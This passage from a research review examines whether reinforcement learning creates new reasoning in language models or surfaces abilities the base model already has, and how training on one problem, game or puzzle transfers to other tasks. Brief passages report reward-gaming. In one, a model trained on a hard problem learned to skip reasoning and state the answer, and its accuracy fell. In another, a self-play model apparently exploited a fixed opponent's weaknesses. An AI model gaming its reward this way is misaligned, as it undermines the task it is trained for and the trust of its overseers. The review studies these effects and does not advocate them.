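Although the base model wrote 96% of the text, the combined answers were nearly as long as the trained model's. They averaged 6,217 tokens, so the other 4% is still about 250 tokens per answer, and each one affects everything the base model writes after it.

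A single token can change whether an answer is correct, as in one AIME question that asks for the number of pairs of integers (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) is in both, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The base model failed all 16 attempts, and two of them ended in 118 because they counted (0, 0) twice. In one answer generated by both models together, the text had just reached 118 when the base model's top-ranked next token would have started a new section, while the trained model's was "Wait". The answer continued with a check for pairs in both families, written mostly by the base model, which identified (0, 0) and corrected the total to 117.

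A pause doesn't always help. In one combined answer to the rhombus problem, which Wen and colleagues used as an example of a right answer from bad reasoning, the base model assumed that the diagonals lie along the axes. The trained model's "Wait" led to a correct doubt about this, but the answer kept the assumption and ended in 959 instead of 480.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the borrowed tokens in 38 successful answers to questions the base model had failed 16 times. Of the borrowed tokens that changed the text, about 75% made ordinary changes to the wording and 12% changed mathematical formatting. Words such as "Alright" and "Wait", together with the prefix "Re", made up less than 3%. Many of the 250 tokens in an answer probably make no difference to the result, but the team did not test which ones matter.

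### The opening word

Every combined answer started with "Alright". To measure the word's effect, Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with it and write the rest alone.

| How the answer is written | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
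| Trained model's first choice wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The opening word recovered 35% of the gain from RL, and the later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Where the models differ, the method both stops drawing tokens at random and uses the trained model's token. The control in the third row makes only the first change, which added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening word, so most of the later improvement comes from using the trained model's tokens.

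The 35% figure is rough, because starting with "Alright, I" instead of "Alright" gave a score of 11.6%, only 17% of the gain, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. Part of the effect may also come from format. In 43% of the combined answers, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which looks like a label from the chat template rather than the start of a solution. Starting the base model's answer with any sensible word might therefore help, but the team did not try other openings.

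### Why inserting "Wait" doesn't work

Zhang and colleagues tried several simple rules for making the base model pause and check its work without further training, but none improved its accuracy. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the model was about to start a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. A similar rule for "Re", as in "Re-examining", lowered it to 4.3%, and both rules together lowered it to 2.3%. Making "Re" more likely instead of inserting it gave about 8.5%, which is within the normal variation between runs.

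Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. All 282 answers that received six or more insertions were wrong, even though the trained model uses the word about that often and does well.

So adding more pauses does not in itself help. A pause is useful after a doubtful step but can disrupt a sound one, and these rules did not separate the two cases. The rules were crude, though, and Zhang and colleagues did not test one that learns where to pause.

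The base model tends to be unsure about the next token at the positions where training changes its probabilities most. The team marked the 10% of positions where the base and trained models' probabilities differed most, then trained a small classifier to find them using little more than the base model's uncertainty. Given one marked and one unmarked position, the classifier ranked the marked one higher about 97% to 98% of the time. Knowing what to write at these positions is harder than finding them, and the base model's first choice there is often not good enough.

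### Higher coverage than the trained model

The combined method also did well over many attempts. With Qwen3-4B, the base model caught up with the trained model by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found with other models, but the combined method was ahead of both.

| Model | Method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
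| Qwen3-4B | Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base model | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained model | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Combined | 27.2% | 51.7% | 72.5% |

For Qwen3-4B at 256 attempts, the combined method leads the trained model by 6.1 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (−0.3 to 10.7). Because the second interval includes zero, the combined method may not solve more problems than the base model. It also runs two models at every token, so the comparison uses equal numbers of attempts but unequal amounts of computation.

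Using the two models for separate answers did not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues let the trained model write 92% of the answers and the base model the rest, which gave the same accuracy on one attempt but solved only 61.5% of the questions within 256 attempts. Raising or lowering the trained model's temperature didn't help either. The advantage seems to come from combining the models within an answer, perhaps because the base model's random draws keep the answers varied. Sixteen answers to the same question had an average of 9.7 different openings with the combined method, 3.2 with the trained model and 15.6 with the base model.

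The same training run produces both the model's useful choices and its lack of variety, but at least some of those choices still work when variety is restored.

### Sharpening the base model without training

In a simple version of the surfacing view, RL only sharpens the base model, making its likely answers more likely and its unlikely ones less likely. If so, a better way of sampling from the base model should achieve the same result without training. Karan and Du (2025) proposed such a method, power sampling, in *Reasoning with Sampling*.

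The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Power sampling aims to draw each answer with a probability proportional to pᵅ, where p is its probability under the base model and α is a number above 1. With α = 4, the value Karan and Du mostly used, an answer that was twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, so the results can be quite different from those of power sampling, which sharpens the distribution over complete answers. Suppose a model can start in two ways. The first leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and the second leads to two possible answers, each with probability 0.3. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 weights the starts by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, and chooses the first only 16% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.4⁴ and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴,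 and chooses the first 61% of the time because it leads to the most likely complete answer.

There are too many possible answers to calculate these probabilities exactly, so the software approximates them. It writes a block of text, picks a random point in the answer so far, and rewrites everything from there. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours higher probability under the base model, without ever checking whether the answer is correct. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block.

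On MATH500, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.5%. Power sampling used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It also beat GRPO on a programming test, by 57.3% to 53.7%, but the GRPO model had been trained only on mathematics. Karan and Du conclude that base models are much better at reasoning than ordinary sampling reveals.

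However, low temperature alone reached 69.0% on MATH500, so more than three-quarters of the improvement came from a standard setting that needs no extra compute. Later work has sped up power sampling, with *Power-SMC* (2026) reporting similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that sharpening mainly changes a small number of positions where the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for RL.

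Karan and Du did not test power sampling on AIME. Zhang and colleagues did, and found no consistent gain. With Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling scored 9.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always taking the most likely token. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it did worse than ordinary sampling in both years. Even on MATH500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL across three models. The base models in this test already sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which raised their starting scores and left less for sharpening to add.

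Power sampling probably failed on AIME because a probable answer to a hard question is often wrong. RL rewards correct answers, so it can raise the probability of a less obvious approach, while power sampling favours answers to which the base model already gives high probability. Repeated text can also be very probable, and the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

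But the test may somewhat understate how well power sampling can work. Zhang and colleagues raised the maximum answer length from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens while keeping the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block. This lengthened each block from 192 to 512 tokens, and Karan and Du warn that longer blocks need more rewrites. The result is evidence against this form of sharpening with this much computation, but a more thorough sampler might do better.

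### Learning when to use a reasoning step

In a more specific version of the surfacing view, the base model can already carry out each kind of reasoning step, and training teaches it when to use each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue for this version in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

The researchers sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into types of behaviour. For each type, they found a vector (a list of numbers) that makes the base model produce that behaviour when added to its internal activity. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and a classifier based on the trained model determines when to add each vector.

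An early version of the paper reported that such hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap between base and trained models. The revised version, which covers nine pairs of models, reports that they recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with RL, but only 11% for models trained on worked solutions from a stronger model (distillation). Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use the mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. This matches the contrast Yue and colleagues found in coverage.

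In these hybrids, though, the base model relies on the trained model for timing, which may be the hard part of a long solution. The experiment also leaves about a quarter of the gap from RL unexplained.

Another experiment suggests that a base model can contain part of a behaviour without being able to use it. Ward, Lin and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B that is related to backtracking. Adding it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled version of the same model, made that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model did not. Training had apparently given an existing signal a new use. This training was distillation rather than RL, so even distillation seems to build partly on what is already in the base model.

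### Features that appear during training

If RL builds something new, the change might be visible inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) claims to have found such a change in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model from the best-known one-problem experiment. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, most of them zero at any moment. Each number is called a feature, and many respond to a recognisable pattern in the text.

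The researchers followed 24,576 features through 29 saved versions of the model, from step 2 to step 58 of RL. They scored each feature by how strongly it responded to words associated with reasoning compared with other words. Thirteen features scored close to zero in the first five versions and clearly above zero by the end. One of these responds to the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a box, one to "we can write", one to the beginnings of structured solutions, and one to words such as "test" and "using". They conclude that RL built these reasoning behaviours from scratch.

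The evidence doesn't support that much. The earliest versions in the comparison had already been through some RL, so the comparison doesn't show directly that the base model lacked the features. The researchers also trained the autoencoder on the final model, which makes it better suited to describing that model than earlier ones. And a rising score may only mean that the model uses certain phrases more often. For example, the feature for "The final answer is" could simply reflect the model learning to finish its answers, which earlier experiments had already shown.

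Other work gives reason for caution about this kind of feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that many supposed reasoning features are better explained as responses to particular words. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) reports features in Llama-3.1-8B that separated high-reward from low-reward answers, but these mostly tracked whether the answer was complete. A boxed result appeared in 99% of the high-reward answers and 69% of the others.

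### What a sparse change can prove

The token experiments are better evidence than the features because they change the answers and measure the effect. They show that the base model can write most of a good solution if something else makes certain choices for it. For example, it could carry out the overlap check in the AIME question once the word "Wait" had prompted it to do so.

A small share of borrowed tokens doesn't show that the base model could have made those choices itself. Suppose that 4% of the tokens in an answer are borrowed, but only two of them matter, and the base model gives each of those two a 10% chance. It would make both choices in one attempt out of 100, so training would only have made an existing solution more common. If eight of the borrowed tokens mattered instead, the base model would make all eight choices once in 100 million attempts, and the solution would be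 new for practical purposes.

The first case is probably closer to the truth for most of these AIME questions, because the base model solved 62% of them within 256 attempts. But the choices are not a minor detail, even on the surfacing view. The rules for inserting "Wait", the base model's own first choices and power sampling all failed to replace them, and only querying the trained model worked. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't show that RL creates reasoning the base model lacked.

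### How one problem could teach these habits

If much of the gain comes from a general tendency to make better choices at uncertain points, that would help explain how one problem could be enough. Almost any solution includes points where the model must decide whether to set up an equation, work out a value, check a result or stop. The wind-pressure problem has several of these, and the model practises them in many wordings. A preference for writing out a substitution or checking a total could carry over to problems on other subjects. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues trained on thousands of problems and nobody seems to have run their token test on a model trained on only one.

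As a partial test, the sample-difficulty paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each of 30 problems separately and tracked how its features changed. Problems that the model could sometimes solve strengthened features that respond to words such as "substituting" and "simplifying", which are useful in any branch of mathematics. Easier problems strengthened features for quickly stating a result. These features are open to the same doubts as the thirteen, but the results suggest that training on one problem can change the model's general writing habits.

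The changes in accuracy were modest. On MATH500, training on the ten problems of medium difficulty raised the score from 64.0% to an average of 67.3%, with a best result of 72.0%. The base model started far above the 36.0% that Wang, Yang and colleagues reported for it, so training presumably had fewer unfinished answers to fix.

The clearest sign that a habit learned on one problem can spread to others comes from a harmful habit. One problem was so hard that the model rarely got it right, but it could earn the reward by stating the answer without any reasoning. Over 58 steps of training on that problem, the model learned to skip the reasoning. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

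## How far training on one task carries over

A habit that a model learns from one maths problem and applies to hundreds of others might also help it in other subjects. Most tests of this idea train the model on something larger than one problem, such as a whole subject, a single game or a family of puzzles. Those tasks offer more practice and variety than one problem, so where training on them fails to carry over, training on one problem is unlikely to do better.

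### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to the other tasks. Models trained with RL carried their gains over more consistently than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, whatever their size or family.

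These models differed in many other ways, so the team also ran a controlled comparison. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, and trained another to imitate solutions to the same problems generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
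| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
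| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

RL improved the scores on all eight tests outside mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning lowered six of them. But the RL copy learned from its own answers and the fine-tuned copy learned from another model's, so the lower scores may come from the unfamiliar text as much as from imitation itself.

To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues calculate each test's relative gain, (trained score − base score) / base score, and average the gains within each group of tests. Their Transferability Index is

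index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A positive index means that the other group of tasks improved too. The reported index for other reasoning tasks is 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for supervised fine-tuning. For tasks that need little reasoning, it is 29.3 for RL and −41.2 for supervised fine-tuning.

The index exaggerates gains on tests where the base model scored very low. ACPBench supplies 87% of the RL model's total relative gain on other reasoning tasks. Applying the formula to the published scores gives about 84 for RL and 86 for supervised fine-tuning, which differs from the reported figures and puts the two methods level. Without ACPBench, the results are about 15 and −1. The index also rises when a model improves little in mathematics, because it divides by the gain in mathematics. A third copy of the model, trained to imitate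 answers Qwen3-32B gave without extended thinking, improved only slightly in mathematics and got an index of 741.5. RL on mathematics therefore carried over better than supervised fine-tuning, but by much less than the reported index values suggest.

Huan and colleagues think RL transfers better than supervised fine-tuning because it changes the model less. After RL, token probabilities stayed closer to the base model's, and the tokens that shifted most were often logical words such as "But" and "So". The researchers also measured the shift in the model's average internal activity. On tasks that need little reasoning, this shift was almost the same for RL and supervised fine-tuning (36.9 and 38.2). The RL model still averaged 53.2% on these tasks and the fine-tuned model 21.1%, so this measure can't explain why supervised fine-tuning did so much more damage.

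### The same data with another model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same maths problems in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and got less encouraging results. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, for 200 steps.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
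| LiveCodeBench | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ACPBench | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| CoQA | 11.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 78.6% |
| MC-TACO | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| IFEval | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

On several tests, one model improved and the other got worse. Qwen became worse at using tools and following instructions, and its score on WildGuardTest, which checks whether a model refuses the right requests, fell from 74.0% to 66.3%. Huan and colleagues found a small gain in instruction following on IFEval with the same base model and data, so the result evidently depends on details of training and testing. The two papers also report different ACPBench scores for the base model, 10.7% and 54.3%. The lower score is probably due to answers that the checker couldn't read, in which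 case much of the apparent transfer to planning was better formatting.

Adding 5,000 programming problems to the maths problems raised Qwen's score on CodeContests, a programming test, from 23.6% with maths alone to 30.2%. But Qwen still forgot some of its earlier skills, and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell further, to 56.7%.

The best transfer result is on BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved. Training on mathematics raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9%. It also raised coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, from 34% to 51% at 1,024 attempts. The base model's coverage rose by only 4 points between 256 and 1,024 attempts, so it would probably need many more attempts to reach 51%. But the same training lowered coverage on AIME 2024, a maths test, from 90% to 83%.

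### How a preference for one approach spreads

Cheng and colleagues attribute these mixed results to the approaches a model prefers. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions before training and 16 after, then used a language model to sort the answers by approach. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, for example, all of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. Sixteen answers per question are too few to show that the base model would never use these new approaches.

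They then work out how such a preference should spread in a simplified model, where the solver picks an approach from a fixed list and carries it out. With a single training problem, the share of approach z on another problem becomes proportional to

(old share of z on the other problem) × (new share of z on the training problem / old share of z on the training problem)^c

where c measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two problems are.

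Suppose training raises the model's use of approach A on the training problem from 20% to 80% and lowers its use of approach B from 80% to 20%, changing their shares by factors of 4 and 1/4. On another problem with c = 0.5, the factors are 2 and 1/2, so if the model used A 10% of the time there, it will now use it 31% of the time. The success rate roughly triples if only A works, and falls from 90% to 69% if only B works.

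The same update can therefore help with one problem and hurt on another that is just as similar to the training problem. This may explain how mathematics training could improve programming but damage tool use in the same model. However, the simplified model assumes that the list of approaches and the internal representations stay fixed. This excludes new procedures from the start, so the result can't be evidence that RL never builds them.

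### Training on a single game

A game can be a harder test of transfer than a school subject, because its rules may have little to do with the test questions. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on Kuhn Poker, a three-card game in which each player gets one card and then bets or folds. Each model played against itself for 400 training steps and got a reward for winning, and the training included no maths problems.

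After reinforcement learning on the game Kuhn Poker alone, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 43.4%. Its score on AMC 2023 rose from 42.4% to 61.2%, but its score on MATH500 rose only from 73.4% to 76.4%. Adding noughts and crosses and a negotiation game to the training brought the average to 44.5%, so one game gave most of the benefit. A copy trained to imitate a stronger model's games of Kuhn Poker averaged 37.4%.

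The opponent mattered too. Training against one that moved at random made the model worse. Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its gains on the reasoning tests levelled off. The model was still losing often enough to get a learning signal, so the gains can't have levelled off simply because the signal ran out. Liu and colleagues think the model had found weaknesses it could keep exploiting, whereas in self-play the opponent improved along with it.

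It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better reasoning. The base models gained most. Qwen3-8B-Base improved by 10.1 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 1.4 from the three-game version. The last two could already answer questions in the expected form, so some of the base models' larger gain may come from learning that form. In a dice game not used in training, the base Qwen model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.2% of the time before training and at least 97.6% of the time after training on any one of the three games. Such a jump looks more like learning to make valid moves than learning to play well. However, the copy that imitated expert games should also have learned to finish its answers, and self-play on Kuhn Poker still beat it by 6 points, which suggests that learning the form doesn't explain the whole gain.

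Liu and colleagues suggest that habits such as working through cases carry over from poker to mathematics. A language model classified 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions from late in training as using case-by-case analysis, though similar frequencies don't prove that one caused the other. Harmful habits could also carry over. When the team used a simpler training method that didn't keep a separate average reward for each player's role, the trained model stopped reasoning and wrote only its move, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

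Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gain in mathematics in *Play to Generalize*, where they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on the arcade game Snake. The rows below show the results of changing one part of the training.

| Training on Snake | Visual mathematics | Geometry | Arithmetic about pictures of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| Full method | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |
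| Without written advice on how to reason | 48.0% | 50.1% | 80.4% |
| With random moves marked as correct | 47.5% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same games | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |

The random-move control shows that practice in the answer format didn't produce the large gain on pictures of blocks. The model needed useful feedback about its moves. In mathematics, most of the small gain disappeared without GPT-4o's written advice, which brought some mathematics into the game through tips such as calculating distances to the nearest apple.

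Xie and colleagues also say their game-trained model beats models trained on mathematics. After training on both Snake and a game about rotated objects, it scored 50.6% on visual mathematics, compared with 50.1% for the maths-trained model MM-Eureka. It led by 28.7 points in geometry, but the lead was that large only because MM-Eureka scored 3.8% on one of the two tests. The model MM-Eureka was trained from scored 45.6% on that test, so MM-Eureka probably had trouble with the answer format.

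### Puzzles and mixtures of games

The SynLogic results showed that training on one puzzle may not carry over even to other types of puzzle. Models trained on many puzzles have done better, and in one case they also improved at very hard mathematics.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT on four types of grid puzzle. The model could solve hardly any at first, so they began by fine-tuning it on correct solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 23% after fine-tuning and to 29% after RL. RL added only six problems, and another training run might have given a different number.

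Fine-tuning taught the model to propose and abandon hypotheses, but RL made it do so less. After RL, the model backtracked 80% less often on the maths problems, and its longest unbroken stretches of calculation and checking doubled in length. This is possibly because once the model could usually recognise the right approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives earned no extra reward. The team then added a reward for correct solutions to which the fine-tuned model assigned low probability. This restored much of the lost behaviour and raised the score to 36%. The result is encouraging for transfer, but the first 7 points of improvement and some of the habits that RL used came from a stronger model's solutions.

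Larger mixtures of games may help more. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text versions of games in *GlyphBench*. The model reached 63.48% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated reasoning exercises, and outperformed versions trained on mathematics and on programming. Many of those exercises are puzzles, which are more like the games than competition mathematics is. According to the paper's review of earlier work, RL on Sokoban or Tetris also improved performance on other games, planning problems and a simulated online shop.

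### Single skills and compound tasks

Many tasks outside the training set combine skills that the model has practised separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether separate practice is enough for such tasks. Its tasks involve data structures such as lists and search trees. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A compound task might continue by deleting the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

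The team trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on single operations and another on compound tasks, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems went up to 30. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but gave only marginal gains on compound tasks, even when the compound task repeated one operation. Training on compound tasks improved performance on both. The gap was wider when insertions and deletions were mixed together. The team found the same pattern with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

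The gap was widest for tasks that split into branches and later combine the results. Every version of the model did nearly perfectly on single steps, yet the one trained on single steps fell almost to zero on the longer compound tasks. Small errors alone would not usually cause this, since a chain of 30 independent steps, each 99% accurate, would still succeed 74% of the time. He et al. point to a second cause: the model's earlier steps lead to situations that single-step practice never covered. In branching tasks, the model also has to find and combine results from much earlier in its answer.

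This seems to conflict with *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, where practice on single steps in invented symbol systems was enough for the model to solve some longer chains. The results may differ because a short string is easier to keep track of than a whole tree that changes with every operation. The comparison by He and colleagues also somewhat favours compound training, because each compound problem includes several operations and so gives more practice per training step.

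### What the model must have met in pretraining

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excludes right answers reached by luck.

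The first experiment tested harder problems, using a model pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Separate copies of the model then practised different ranges with GRPO. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised accuracy on one attempt but never the share solved within 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised the share of them solved within 128 attempts by up to 42 points. The copy trained on that range also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it hadn't practised and the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were much too hard gave little benefit.

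A second experiment tested whether RL could teach a model to solve harder problems in a new setting. Pretraining included problems about zoo animals with up to 20 operations and a varying number of very simple problems about teachers and schools. RL then used both settings equally. When school problems made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model failed to learn to solve harder ones. When they made up 1%, or about 100 million tokens, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Because half the RL problems were about schools, the experiment shows what a model needs before it can learn in a new setting, not whether it can learn in one setting and perform in another without practice.

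Developers can also supply missing skills in mid-training, an extra stage of next-token prediction on selected material between pretraining and RL. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of it for mid-training gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of it for RL after a shorter mid-training stage worked better, and the combination beat RL alone by 10.8 points. This fits the finding that Llama learned far more from eight maths problems after extra training on mathematical text and worked reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used models with only 100 million parameters, so the 1% threshold and the best division of computing may not hold for larger models.

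### Conditions for transfer

The clearest requirement is that the model can already do the basic steps in both the training task and the field where it is supposed to improve. For example, the string-function training helped with Countdown only when the model already knew the game's basics.

How hard the training task should be depends on the aim. A problem the model can nearly solve is enough to make its existing habits more reliable, as the wind-pressure problem shows. To extend what the model can solve, Zhang and colleagues recommend a curriculum of problems that it fails on the first attempt but solves if given many attempts. One-problem training can't provide such a curriculum, because its only problem soon becomes easy.

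The number of tasks seems to matter less than what they make the model do. Adding two games to Kuhn Poker raised the average by only 1.1 points, whereas replacing a fixed opponent with one that kept improving made a clear difference. Likewise, training on single operations, however many, gave the model no practice in combining them. A useful training task therefore has to keep producing new situations and require the combinations the model will need later. A single maths problem can require those combinations but can't keep producing new situations, so all the variety has to come from the model's own attempts.
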